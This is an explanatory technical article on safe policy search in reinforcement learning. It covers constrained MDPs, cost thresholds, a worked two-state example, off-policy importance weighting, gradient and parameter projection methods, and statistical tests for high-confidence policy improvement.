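# Safe policy search: gradient-based reinforcement learning under a safety threshold

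## The problem: more reward without crossing a safety threshold

Safe policy search is a family of reinforcement learning methods that improve an agent's behaviour step by step while keeping a measure of danger below a set limit. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. At each time step, the agent is in some state of its environment (a robot's position and joint angles, say), takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. This setup is called a Markov decision process. The agent's policy, π, gives the probability of each available action in every state. The agent does not know the transition probabilities beforehand and has only the states and rewards it encounters to learn from.

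In policy search, an engineer chooses the form of the policy in advance, now usually a neural network, and the learner adjusts its parameters θ. The goal is to raise the return J(θ), the expected sum of rewards when the agent follows the policy π_θ. In long or endless tasks, a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. The standard algorithm repeatedly runs the current policy for a batch of episodes, uses them to estimate the gradient ∇J(θ) (the direction in which the return rises fastest), and moves the parameters a short way in that direction. Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2019), in *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients*, note that these methods suit physical machines because they handle continuous states and actions, cope with noisy sensors, and let the designer decide which policies the learner can choose from.

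Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, and the errors can be dangerous. Most of its successes came from simulators, where a crash does no harm. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei expect simulators to fall short for very complex systems and for systems that deal with people, so that training will move into the real world. A bad intermediate policy there can break a machine or hurt someone, even if the final policy is good.

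### Reward, cost and threshold

The usual way to pose the problem is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Next to the reward, the environment gives out a second signal, the cost C, which marks danger. Its expected discounted sum under the policy is the cost return J_C(θ), and a human sets a threshold d for it. The task is then

maximise J(θ) subject to J_C(θ) ≤ d.

A policy that meets the constraint is feasible. There can be several costs, each with its own threshold. Eitan Altman worked out the theory of CMDPs in 1999, and *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) calls the CMDP the prevalent formalism in the field. Ray and colleagues at OpenAI built *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated robot tasks, to measure progress. By default, its cost is 1 at every step at which the robot does something unsafe, such as entering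 a marked danger area or touching a fragile vase, and 0 otherwise.

Ray and colleagues see two problems with subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward. The right penalty can't be calculated from the desired level of safety before running the algorithm, and even a penalty that produces a safe final policy does nothing for safety during training. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) shows how much the size of the penalty matters. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot earned reward by running round a circle wider than its safe zone. It accumulated massive safety costs with a penalty coefficient of 1, but never learned to earn any reward when the coefficient was 5.

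Critics of the CMDP object that a cost function is about as easy to get wrong as a reward function, so constraints might merely move the problem of specifying what people want from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues answer that a cost function can be trained from human judgments, just as a reward function can, and that a rule against striking people carries over from task to task, whereas a reward for assembling one product is of little use for the next. That seems right, but every guarantee still depends on the cost function that somebody wrote down or trained.

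The constraint also limits only the average cost across runs. If entering a hazard has a cost of 1 and the threshold is 0.1, a feasible policy may enter the hazard in one run out of ten. Kushwaha and colleagues describe stricter constraints that must hold at every step. Learning is harder under these constraints, and engineers often enforce them with a separate safety filter.

A toy environment with two states is enough to show most of what goes wrong. Every episode starts in state A. With probability p the agent makes a detour to state B and earns a reward of 1 for doing so; otherwise the episode ends. In B it enters a hazard with probability p, at a cost of 1, and then the episode ends in any case. The policy has one parameter, p, a sort of boldness that acts in both states. Over two steps there is no need to discount, so

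J(p) = p and J_C(p) = p · p = p².

With d = 0.1, the feasible policies are those with p up to √0.1, about 0.316, and the best is p ≈ 0.316. The optimum is on the threshold, as in any CMDP where the constraint affects the optimum. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes what happens near such a point using the gradients of reward and cost. If their inner product is positive, a plain step towards more reward also raises the cost. Here the gradients are 1 and 2p, so this conflict exists at every p above zero.

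It exists only because A and B share a parameter. An agent that could set its behaviour in the two states separately would always take the detour and never enter the hazard, earning a return of 1 with zero cost. Neural networks are closer to the shared case because the same weights govern behaviour in many states, and a change that makes the agent bolder in one state tends to make it bolder in others.

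### Safe at the end, on average, or at every update

"Safe" can describe the final policy, the training run as a whole, or every policy produced during training. A method may be safe in one of these senses but not the others.

When an agent learns in simulation and only the finished controller is deployed, it is enough for the final policy to be safe. Papini and colleagues contrast this with learning on the physical system, which is necessary when there is no reliable simulator. The agent then has to run a series of mediocre policies before it reaches a good one. Because the performance of most algorithms fluctuates during learning, some of those policies may be dangerous even if the final one is safe.

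Safety on average limits the total cost incurred during training. Ray and colleagues recommend that researchers report the final policy's return, its cost return, and the cost rate, which is the sum of all costs incurred during training divided by the number of steps. If the cost rate times the average episode length is at most d, then training episodes stayed within the threshold on average. This measure is attractive because a lower rate means that fewer unsafe things actually happened. But Ray and colleagues concede that a training run whose costs swing wildly can have the same rate as a steady one.

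The two-state example shows how much an average can hide. Let the learner alternate between p = 0 and p ≈ 0.447. The cost returns are 0 and 0.2, the average is exactly 0.1, and every second policy has twice the permitted cost. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, call this error cancellation and separate two ways of adding up violations over K episodes:

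weak: the sum of J_C − d, in which safe episodes pay for unsafe ones;

strong: the sum of max(0, J_C − d), in which they do not.

For the alternating learner, the weak sum is zero after any even number of episodes, while the strong sum grows by 0.1 every second episode and reaches 50 after a thousand. The weak sum lets cautious episodes cancel unsafe ones, but a car that hits a wall in one episode does not undo the crash by driving too cautiously in the next. Müller and colleagues point out that earlier guarantees for a popular class of methods, which put an adjustable penalty on cost, bounded only the weak sum, and that researchers have observed these swings in practice. The same cancellation affects guarantees for a "mixture policy", which is drawn at random from all the policies that training produced. The draw meets the threshold on average even if half of the candidates do not.

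Even a good bound on the strong sum permits some violations, typically early ones. The strictest requirement is that every policy θ_k the agent runs satisfies J_C(θ_k) ≤ d. Achiam and colleagues aim for this but promise only "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration". *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) similarly tries to keep the cost of data collection near or below the threshold throughout training. Its method explores with one policy and tests another, so it reports the two costs separately. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that every policy its algorithm executes is safe, provided that its confidence bounds on the costs and the transition probabilities all hold. Any learner that has to find out about its environment from samples needs some condition of this kind.

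### Where a policy spends its time

To meet the strictest demand, the learner has to know the cost return of a policy before running it. This is difficult because a new policy not only acts differently in familiar states but also reaches different states. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) notes that a single state may satisfy every constraint now and still lead to a violation later, depending on the policy followed from there. In the example, nothing bad can happen in state A itself, but whether anything bad follows depends on p.

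The tool for keeping track of this is the state-visitation distribution, which gives the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state:

d^π(s) = (1−γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s | π).

(The literature uses the letter d both for this and for the threshold; the distribution carries a superscript.) For a finite number of states there is a closed form. Let μ be the vector of starting probabilities and P_π the matrix whose entries are the probabilities of moving from one state to another under π. After t steps the state probabilities are P_π^t μ, and the geometric series sums to

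d^π = (1−γ) Σ_t (γP_π)^t μ = (1−γ)(I − γP_π)^(-1) μ.

In the example, the only possible move, apart from ending the episode, is from A to B, with probability p. Therefore P_π² = 0 and (I − γP_π)⁻¹ = I + γP_π. The expected discounted numbers of visits are 1 for A and γp for B. Without discounting, they are 1 and p.

Both kinds of return follow directly from these visits. For the cost,

J_C(π) = 1/(1−γ) · Σ_s d^π(s) Σ_a π(a|s) C(s,a).

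If the cost depends only on the state, J_C is a linear function of d^π. If it also depends on the action, J_C is linear in the product x(s,a) = d^π(s)π(a|s), the share of time that the policy spends in s taking action a. For small problems, as Kushwaha and colleagues explain, one can treat the shares x(s,a) as the unknowns, add an equation for each state that balances arrivals against time spent there, and solve the CMDP exactly as a linear programme. The best policy may be random, since mixing actions can meet a threshold exactly where always choosing the same action in a state would overshoot it or fall short.

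However, the method needs a known environment with few states, and the problem is no longer linear when the unknowns are the parameters θ. The returns depend on θ through the inverse of a matrix and contain products of action probabilities. If the example has two separate parameters, p_A for the detour and p_B for the hazard, the cost return becomes p_A · p_B. The settings (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1) both have a cost of 0.1 and are feasible. Their midpoint, (0.55, 0.55), has a cost of about 0.30, three times the threshold. So the feasible set is not convex, and a straight line from one safe policy to another can pass through unsafe ones.

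Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, use the same kind of product to show that the ordinary return is not concave. In their example, the agent receives a reward r only if it chooses correctly in two consecutive states. With one parameter setting, the agent makes each correct choice with probability 3/4, for a return of 9r/16. With another, the probability is 1/4 and the return is r/16. The setting halfway between has a return of r/4, less than the average of the two. They also show that gradient ascent still finds the best policy given a separate parameter for each state and action, exact gradients, and starting states that cover the environment well enough. But that result concerns only the reward of the final policy, whereas a safety threshold that applies at every update also constrains the intermediate policies.

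Gradient methods work at all because of the policy gradient theorem. Let Q^π(s,a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. Then

∇J(θ) = 1/(1−γ) · E[ ∇log π_θ(a|s) · Q^π(s,a) ],

where s follows d^π and a follows π_θ. The factor ∇log π_θ(a|s) is the direction in parameter space that makes action a likelier in state s, and Q^π weights it by how well the action turns out. What is remarkable about the formula is something missing from it: the gradient of d^π. Changing θ does change the states that the policy visits, but the effect is already inside Q^π, so samples from the current policy suffice. Replacing rewards by costs gives ∇J_C in the same way.

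The example confirms this. In A, raising p increases the probability of the detour at rate 1, and the detour leads to an expected cost of p. In B, which the agent reaches with probability p, raising p increases the probability of the hazard at rate 1, and the hazard has a cost of 1. A and B therefore each contribute p, and their sum, 2p, is the derivative of p².

A gradient is reliable only for very small steps. At p = 0.2 the cost is 0.04 and its slope is 0.4, so a straight-line forecast puts the threshold at p = 0.35. The true cost there is 0.1225. An exact formula for finite steps does exist, the performance difference lemma, which Agarwal and colleagues credit to Sham Kakade and John Langford. It uses the advantage A^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s), where V^π(s) is the expected return from state s under π. The advantage measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that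 state. For any two policies π and π′,

J(π′) − J(π) = 1/(1−γ) · E[ A^π(s,a) ],

where s follows d^π′ and a follows π′.

The proof takes a few lines. Run the new policy π′ and, at each step t, add up the discounted differences γ^t (γV^π(s_{t+1}) − V^π(s_t)). Neighbouring terms cancel, and all that remains of the sum is −V^π(s_0), whose expected value is −J(π). Hence

J(π′) − J(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t ( r_t + γV^π(s_{t+1}) − V^π(s_t) ) ],

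where the expectation is over runs of π′. Given s_t and a_t, the expected value of the inner bracket is Q^π(s_t,a_t) − V^π(s_t), which is the advantage. Grouping the discounted steps by state brings in d^π′ and the factor 1/(1−γ), and the lemma follows. It holds for the cost return too, with cost advantages in place of reward advantages.

For the step from p = 0.2 to p′ = 0.35, the new policy's average cost advantage in A is 0.35 × 0.2 − 0.04 = 0.03. In B it is 0.35 − 0.2 = 0.15, and the new policy reaches B with probability 0.35, so B contributes 0.0525. The total is 0.0825, which is exactly the rise in cost from 0.04 to 0.1225. Only the probability of reaching B requires knowing which states the new policy visits. That is easy to work out with two states, but in a real environment nobody knows d^π′ until the new policy has run. Using the old policy's probability of 0.2 instead gives a predicted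 cost of exactly 0.10, which is on the threshold, while the true cost of 0.1225 is above it. Constrained Policy Optimization makes this substitution and bounds the error.

### Why a candidate policy is hard to check

The obvious check is to run the candidate for a while and count. This has the plain defect that the test exposes people and equipment to the very policy whose safety is in doubt. It is also slow. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple way to put a number on it. For n independent runs, each with a cost between 0 and 1, the probability that the true mean exceeds the observed mean by more than t is at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for n gives

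n = ln(20) / (2t²),

where t is the gap between the observed cost and the threshold. Suppose, generously, that the observed mean happens to equal the true cost p². With d = 0.1, certifying a candidate at 95 per cent confidence then takes the following effort.

| p | True cost return | Runs needed | Expected hazard entries during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.01 | about 185 | 2 |
| 0.20 | 0.04 | about 416 | 17 |
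| 0.25 | 0.0625 | about 1,065 | 67 |
| 0.30 | 0.09 | about 15,000 | 1,350 |

All four candidates are safe by the definition of the problem, but confirming this for the last one means entering the hazard about 1,350 times. At p ≈ 0.316, the best safe policy, the gap is zero, so no number of runs can confirm that the policy is safe. Hoeffding's inequality is crude for rare events because it ignores their small variance. A normal approximation lowers the number of runs to roughly 170 for p = 0.25 and 2,400 for p = 0.30. The most rewarding policies still need the most runs, because they have the smallest gaps and the number of runs grows with the inverse square of the gap.

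Each certificate also covers only one candidate, and training goes through hundreds or thousands. For their four-legged robot, Achiam and colleagues collected 100,000 steps per update in runs of up to 500 steps, which is about 200 full-length runs. With 200 runs in the two-state example, Hoeffding's margin is about 0.087, so only policies with a true cost below about 0.013 would be likely to pass. That limits p to 0.116 and the reward to little more than a third of what is safely available.

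The alternative is to judge the candidate from data that earlier policies have already produced. Achiam and colleagues identify this step, off-policy evaluation, as the reason why the constrained update is so hard to carry out directly. The basic technique is importance weighting. The old policy π and the candidate π′ face the same environment, so when one divides the probability of a whole run under π′ by its probability under π, the unknown transition probabilities cancel and only the action probabilities remain:

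w = Π_t π′(a_t|s_t) / π(a_t|s_t).

Multiplying the cost of each old run by its weight w and averaging gives an unbiased estimate of the candidate's cost return. For example, if the old data come from p = 0.2 and the candidate has p′ = 0.3, a run that ends in the hazard has weight (0.3/0.2)² = 2.25. Such runs make up 4 per cent of the old data, so the estimate is 0.04 × 2.25 = 0.09, which is the candidate's true cost return.

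Over two steps the weights are harmless, but over long runs they can become extreme, because the ratios multiply. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps gives a weight of about 13,800, and a ratio of 0.9 gives about 0.00003. How much this matters depends on how the estimate is used. Suppose that at every step the candidate raises the probability of one of two equally likely actions from 50 to 55 per cent. The ratios are then 1.1 and 0.9, runs in which all the ratios are the same are extremely rare, and the average squared weight is only 1.01^100, or about 2.7. That is good enough for a rough estimate. But a guarantee based on Hoeffding's inequality is close to worthless, because the inequality depends on the largest possible value, and a weight of up to 13,800 multiplies the required number of runs by about 190 million. A larger change makes even the rough estimate unreliable. If the probability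 goes from 50 to 75 per cent, the average squared weight after 100 steps is 1.25^100, or nearly five billion, and a handful of old runs determine the result.

Reweighting old runs can't show what happens in states the old policy never visited. A learner that starts at p = 0 has a cost return of exactly zero and has never visited state B, so it has no runs through B to reweight. It has to raise p before it can find out how dangerous B is.

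## Constraints written directly on the parameters

If someone can mark out the safe policies beforehand as a region of parameter space, the learner only has to compare a candidate policy's parameters with the region's boundaries. It doesn't need to test the policy or predict which states the policy will visit.

### Projecting the gradient

Eiji Uchibe and Kenji Doya introduced this older method in 2007. As Uchibe and Doya explain in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning from Intrinsic and Extrinsic Rewards* (2009), it combines the policy gradient with gradient projection, a technique from 1960 for optimisation under constraints. After each episode, the agent has estimates of the average reward, of the average of each constrained signal, and of all their gradients. (Uchibe and Doya set lower limits on extra rewards, which amounts to setting upper limits on costs.) A constraint becomes active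 when its estimate reaches or crosses the limit. While no constraint is active, the agent takes an ordinary gradient step. Otherwise it first removes from the reward gradient g the part that lies along the cost gradient n:

g − (g·n / n·n) n.

The remaining part of g is at right angles to n, so a small step in that direction leaves the cost roughly unchanged. With several active constraints, the agent collects their gradients as the columns of a matrix N and multiplies g by P = I − N(NᵀN)⁻¹Nᵀ, which removes all of those directions at once. If a constraint is already violated, the agent adds a "restoration move" back towards the feasible region.

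Uchibe and Doya tried this on a decision problem with three states, three constraints and nine policy parameters, in 20 runs. The method met the constraints from early on, and its main reward kept rising. A learner that maximised the sum of all the rewards earned more of the main reward but broke one of the constraints. In a second simulation, a two-link robot arm learned to touch objects but was supposed to avoid one of them, a star. It touched the star early in training and learned to stay away from it after about 1,000 episodes.

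Achiam and colleagues point out that gradient projection can't prevent a policy from becoming unsafe in the first place. In the two-state example, a learner at p = 0.3 has a cost return of 0.09, which is below the threshold of 0.1, so the constraint is inactive and doesn't alter the next step. A step of 0.05 takes the learner to p = 0.35 and a cost of 0.1225, which it detects only by running the new policy. Even a full restoration move, calculated from the slope at 0.35, would end at p ≈ 0.318, still slightly too high because the cost curve bends. Uchibe and Doya multiplied the move by 0.02, which slows the recovery further.

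### Projecting the parameters

With a known safe region, the learner can take whatever step it likes and then move the resulting parameters to the nearest safe point before running anything. Bou Ammar, Tutunov and Eaton (2015), in *Safe Policy Search for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Sublinear Regret*, do this for an agent that faces a series of tasks. Task t has its own policy parameters α_t and its own safety constraints,

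A_t α_t ≤ b_t,

where the matrix A_t and the vector b_t are known in advance. Each row is one linear inequality, and together the rows enclose a convex region with flat sides.

A projection with two parameters can be worked out by hand. Suppose a motor applies the torque u = α₁x + α₂v, where x is position and v is velocity, both scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and the torque must stay between −2 and 2. The largest torque occurs at a corner of the range of states and equals |α₁| + |α₂|, so the torque limit amounts to four linear inequalities, ±α₁ ± α₂ ≤ 2, which enclose a diamond.

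Let the current parameters be (1.2, 0.6), for a peak torque of 1.8, and let the gradient step add (0.8, 0.4). The result, (2, 1), has a peak torque of 3 and violates α₁ + α₂ ≤ 2 by 1. To reach the nearest safe point, the learner takes this excess off in equal parts:

(2, 1) − ((3 − 2)/2) · (1, 1) = (1.5, 0.5).

The peak torque is now exactly 2, and the other three inequalities hold as well. Gradient projection would have run the motor with (2, 1), because no constraint was active at the starting point.

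"Nearest" depends on how one measures distance. Bou Ammar and colleagues use a Bregman divergence, which starts from a convex function Ω and measures how far Ω at one point lies above its own tangent at another:

B(α, α̃) = Ω(α) − Ω(α̃) − ∇Ω(α̃)·(α − α̃).

If Ω is the sum of the squared parameters, B is the ordinary squared distance and the projection of (2, 1) is (1.5, 0.5), as before. With Ω = 4α₁² + α₂², a change to α₁ counts four times as much as an equal change to α₂, and the projection is (1.8, 0.2). Both points are safe, but the second keeps α₁ closer to its original value and reduces α₂ more.

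### Several tasks with a shared basis

Bou Ammar and colleagues mainly wanted an agent that learns new tasks faster by reusing what it learned on old ones. They therefore write each task's parameters as α_t = L s_t, where the columns of the matrix L are k building blocks common to all tasks and the short vector s_t contains their weights for task t.

Because the tasks share L, learning one task can make another task's policy unsafe. Suppose L has the single column (1, 0.5), and two tasks with the torque limit above use s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 1.3. Their peak torques are 1.5 and 1.95. Practice on the first task then changes the column to (1.2, 0.6). The first task's peak torque rises to 1.8, which is still within the limit, but the second's rises to 2.34, which exceeds it, even though the agent did not practice the second task. The projection therefore has to enforce the constraints of every task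 seen so far.

Each round has two stages. The learner first ignores the constraints and uses a standard policy gradient to improve L with the mixes held fixed, then the mixes with L held fixed. It then projects the result onto the set that satisfies the constraints. In principle, Ω includes the losses of all previous rounds, which would make the projection slower each time. Bou Ammar and colleagues replace the loss with a linear approximation around the last safe solution. A linear function equals its own tangent, so it adds nothing to a Bregman divergence, and Ω reduces to a weighted sum of the squared entries of L and of the mixes.

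Their theorem bounds regret, the total loss over R rounds minus the total loss of the best fixed choice within the safe set. With step size η, the bound has one term proportional to ηR and another proportional to 1/η. Setting η = 1/√R makes both of order √R, so the bound on average regret per round shrinks like 1/√R. Going from 100 rounds to 10,000 cuts that bound by a factor of ten.

Safety comes entirely from the projection. The theorem shows that learning within the safe set does nearly as well as the best policy there, but the bound applies only to the straight-line losses. It would carry over to the original loss if that loss were convex, but the loss depends on the product of L and the mixes, so it is not jointly convex in them. The loss is also only a stand-in for performance, since it is the negative log-probability of the actions in the observed runs. The published formula absorbs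 the costs of those runs into a constant, so a policy has a low loss if it makes the observed actions likely, whether or not they were good.

### The experiments

Bou Ammar and colleagues tested the method on three simulated systems: a mass on a spring, a pole balanced on a cart, and a quadrotor drone. They made ten tasks for each system by varying physical properties such as the quadrotor's inertia. In each round, the learner observed one task through 50 runs of 150 steps. Training took from 150 rounds for the mass to 10,000 for the quadrotor. They compared the method with an ordinary policy gradient learner and with PG-ELLA, their earlier method for sharing knowledge between tasks. Neither accounts for constraints.

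Without constraints, the new method started better and learned faster than both the ordinary learner and PG-ELLA, even though the ordinary learner received 50 extra runs per iteration on the mass and the cart-pole. For the safety tests, the researchers restricted the parameters to prespecified regions. On the two simpler systems, they plotted the path of two parameters during training. The new method's path stayed within the region, while the other two could leave it. On the quadrotor, the new method needed one observation of a task to obtain parameters that satisfied the constraints, compared with 545 for the ordinary learner and 510 for PG-ELLA.

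The dramatic quadrotor figures provide little information, because a projection puts the parameters into the region at the first update by construction, and the two competing methods were not given the region. The tests measured whether parameters lay inside a chosen set, which does not show whether that set kept the drone from crashing. The first batch of runs also comes before the first projection, so the method needs a safe initial policy. For the quadrotor, this was a linear quadratic regulator, a classical controller computed from a model of the system.

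### When a physical limit is linear in the parameters

Bou Ammar and colleagues write that their constraints can express limits on joint torque, acceleration or position, depending on the application. This is true of torque in the motor example, because the torque in any given state is a weighted sum of the parameters. But the limit holds only for states within the assumed range. If the velocity reaches 2, the parameters (1.5, 0.5) can produce a torque of 2.5, so whether the torque stays within its limit again depends on which states the policy visits. The theory here also uses Gaussian policies, and Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so a constraint on the parameters can bound only the average torque in each state unless the motor itself cuts off the excess.

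Position is harder, because it results from many actions in a row. Take a cart whose position changes by x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_t, where w_t is a random push, and a controller u_t = −k x_t. Starting from zero, its position after three steps is

x₃ = w₂ + (1 − k)w₁ + (1 − k)²w₀.

Each further step raises the highest power of k by one, so a limit on position is no longer a linear limit on k, even though the cart and the controller are both linear.

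A different choice of parameters avoids this problem. In *Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances*, Agarwal, Bullins and colleagues (2019) fix the feedback on the state and learn only how the controller responds to recent pushes. For the cart, one such controller is u_t = −x_t + m w_{t−1}, where m is learned. Substituting it gives x_{t+1} = m w_{t−1} + w_t, which is linear in m. If no push is larger than 1 and the position must stay within 1.5 of zero, the constraint is |m| ≤ 0.5. However, this method requires knowing the dynamics, because the controller works out each past push by subtracting the predicted movement from the actual one.

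Li, Das and Li (2020), in *Online Optimal Control with Affine Constraints*, turn this into a complete safe learning algorithm. They assume known linear dynamics, bounded pushes and at least one linear controller that is safe with some margin. Limits on states and actions then become a flat-sided region for the parameters, and the learner projects onto it after every gradient step. Old parameters still affect the system after an update. In the cart example, the action is (m_t − 1)w_{t−1} − m_{t−1}w_{t−2}, which depends on both the current and previous values of m. Li and colleagues therefore shrink the region by a buffer zone, which must be wider if the gradient steps are larger. With suitable settings, every state and action stays within its limits for all pushes up to the assumed size, and regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of time steps. Bou Ammar and colleagues' constraints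 were meant to express this kind of safety, but they were assumed rather than derived from the physics.

### Neural networks and the cost of the projection

In a neural network, even the torque in a single state is not linear in the parameters, because the weights of successive layers multiply. The smallest case has two weights and a torque of w₁w₂x. As in the two-state example, a limit on the product gives a non-convex safe set, so no set of linear inequalities describes the safe weights exactly. Keeping both weights between −1.41 and 1.41 satisfies the motor's torque limit of 2 and gives a convex set, but it rules out (4, 0.5) and many other safe settings.

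*Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems* (Gu, Yin and colleagues, 2021) constructs a much more refined inner region of this kind. It aims for stability, meaning that the system returns to its rest state from any starting point. The set of parameters that achieve this is generally non-convex, even for linear controllers. Gu and colleagues treat each unit's activation function as an unknown curve between two straight lines and look for network parameters that keep the system stable for every such curve. After a change of variables, this requirement becomes a convex condition on a matrix, and the learner projects back onto the set that satisfies it after each policy gradient step. In simulations that included steering a vehicle and regulating the frequency of a power grid, the method needed fewer samples than plain policy gradient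 and ended with a higher reward. It requires complete knowledge of the system in the linear case and partial knowledge otherwise, and stability alone does not keep a vehicle out of a particular place.

Gu and colleagues' method and Bou Ammar and colleagues' method both solve a semidefinite programme, an optimisation problem whose unknowns include a matrix that must have no negative eigenvalues. The matrix in Gu and colleagues' condition has two rows for every unit in the network, plus more for the states of the system and the controller's memory, so a network with 1,000 units requires a matrix with over 2,000 rows. Bou Ammar and colleagues' unknown matrix is smaller, only k by k. But their semidefinite programme fixes only the length of each task's parameter vector, not its direction, so a further optimisation over the mixes, a second-order cone programme, has to enforce the full constraints.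 It has one equation per parameter for every task seen so far, or 100,000 equations per update for ten tasks and a network with 10,000 weights.

Achiam and colleagues give this amount of computation as a reason the method doesn't suit deep reinforcement learning, and they also call the assumption of linear constraints limiting. The second objection seems more serious. Faster computers would help with the equations, but nobody knows how to write down a matrix A_t that separates the safe weights of a large network from the unsafe ones.

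Some newer work on neural controllers avoids a large projection at every update. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) projects each row of a weight matrix separately, which takes little compute but guarantees only that the network's output is well defined. *Learning Neural Controllers with Optimality and Stability Guarantees Using Input-Output Dissipativity* (2025) does not project the parameters. It trains a controller on the states where it performs worst until it passes a verifier, so only the final controller is certified. For large networks that must stay safe during training, most methods, including some that still project, replace the known region with an estimate of the cost return. That estimate again requires some information about the states the next policy will visit.

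## Never doing worse: statistical tests and safe step sizes

When the safe parameters are unknown but the current policy is acceptable, an engineer can require every new policy to do at least as well as the current one. Methods built on this idea represent danger only through the reward. A crash counts as a large negative reward, so a dangerous policy has a low return, and "safe" means that the return never falls below a baseline. The strictest version, monotonic improvement, uses the previous policy's return as the baseline at every update.

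The two-state example needs one change to fit. The detour still earns 1, but entering the hazard now brings a reward of −2 instead of a cost, so

J(p) = p − 2p².

The return peaks at 0.125 for p = 0.25 and turns negative above p = 0.5.

### Policy oscillation

Most learning algorithms raise the return in the long run but not at every update, a pattern researchers call policy oscillation. In the example, the gradient is 1 − 4p. A learner that starts at p = 0.05, with a return of 0.045, and uses a step size of 0.6 moves to p = 0.53. Its return falls to −0.032, and the share of runs in which it enters the hazard rises from 0.25 per cent to 28 per cent. If it then cuts the step size to 0.25, the next update takes it to p = 0.25. This policy is optimal, but inspecting it would not reveal the bad policy that came before it.

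Errors in estimated values cause oscillation too. Policy iteration estimates the value of every action under the current policy, then switches to the action with the highest value in each state. With exact values, no switch makes the policy worse. But large problems require approximate values, and *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) describes how their errors can lead the algorithm to switch to worse actions. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) shows that if the estimated state values are off by at most ε, one switch can lower performance by up to 2γε/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, this bound is 1.98, almost twice the length of the scale, so it doesn't rule out any possible drop in performance.

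### A statistical test before each change

One remedy is to leave the learner's proposals unrestricted but test each one on old data before running it. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents an algorithm that does this. The user chooses a lower limit on the return and a failure probability δ, such as 5 per cent. From recorded runs, the algorithm outputs either a new policy or "No Solution Found", in which case the old policy stays in use. The probability that it outputs a policy whose true return is below the limit is at most δ.

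A learner needs data both to find a good candidate policy and to test it, and using the same runs for both would invalidate the test. If the learner runs independent tests on 20 unsafe candidates, each with a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. Thomas and colleagues therefore use a fifth of the runs to search for a candidate and keep the other four fifths to test that one policy once.

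During the search, the algorithm uses the training runs to predict the lower bound that the later test will produce for each candidate policy. Among the policies predicted to pass, it picks the one with the highest estimated return. If none are predicted to pass, it picks the one with the highest predicted bound. With few runs, the search tends to find policies that look excellent on the training data and then fail the test. An optional safeguard limits the search to mixtures of the initial policy and a new one. In an equal mixture, an action that had a probability of 0.4 can end up only between 0.2 and 0.7. The algorithm sets the proportions by cross-validation on the training runs.

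The test itself uses importance weights. The algorithm rescales all returns to lie between 0 and 1 and multiplies the return of each test run by its weight, which gives n numbers X_i whose expected value is the candidate's return. Because a few of these can be enormous, it caps them at a value c. With probability at least 1 − δ, the candidate's return is then no lower than

mean of min(X_i, c) − 7c·ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − √(2v·ln(2/δ) / n),

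where v is the sample variance of the capped numbers. Capping can only lower the mean, so a lower bound on the capped mean is also a lower bound on the true return. A low cap discards a lot of return and a high one widens the margin, so the algorithm sets aside a twentieth of the test runs to choose c.

If n = 720, δ = 0.05, c = 10 and v = 1, the two deductions are about 0.12 and 0.10. Hoeffding's inequality, with weights of up to 13,800 as in the earlier 100-step example, would deduct about 630 from a quantity that can't exceed 1.

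The same reasoning applies to behaviour that the old policies never tried. Runs that only the candidate could produce are missing from the data, so they add nothing to the mean. This has the same effect as giving them a return of 0, the lowest possible. A candidate that relies on untried behaviour fails the test, even if that behaviour is harmless.

Thomas and colleagues also offer two tighter bounds. One is Student's t-test, which assumes the average is normally distributed, and the other is a bootstrap, which estimates the distribution of the average by resampling the data 2,000 times. Either can exceed the permitted error rate, so they call these versions "semi-safe".

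They tested all three versions on Mountain Car, a standard simulation in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The limit was the estimated return of the initial policy, and δ was 0.05. With 50 runs, the capped bound never changed the policy. It produced improvements with 900 runs, or with 400 when combined with the mixture safeguard. With 5,000 runs, all three versions went directly to an optimal policy. In a second experiment, the algorithm repeated the procedure every 50 runs and gathered new data with the best policy accepted so far. The bootstrap version then found its first improvements after as few as 50 runs. Fewer than 0.6 per cent of trials wrongly accepted a policy, against the 5 per cent allowed, so even the semi-safe tests stayed well within the error limit on this problem.

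Repeating the test weakens the guarantee, though. The 2015 paper put the chance of accepting a bad policy over k rounds at no more than 2δ. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to kδ. At 5 per cent per round, the bound reaches 100 per cent after 20 rounds. A user who wants a guarantee for the whole of training has to use a smaller δ in every round, which requires more data. The version in the experiments also reuses test runs that influenced which policies it ran, and its strict guarantee covers only the first change.

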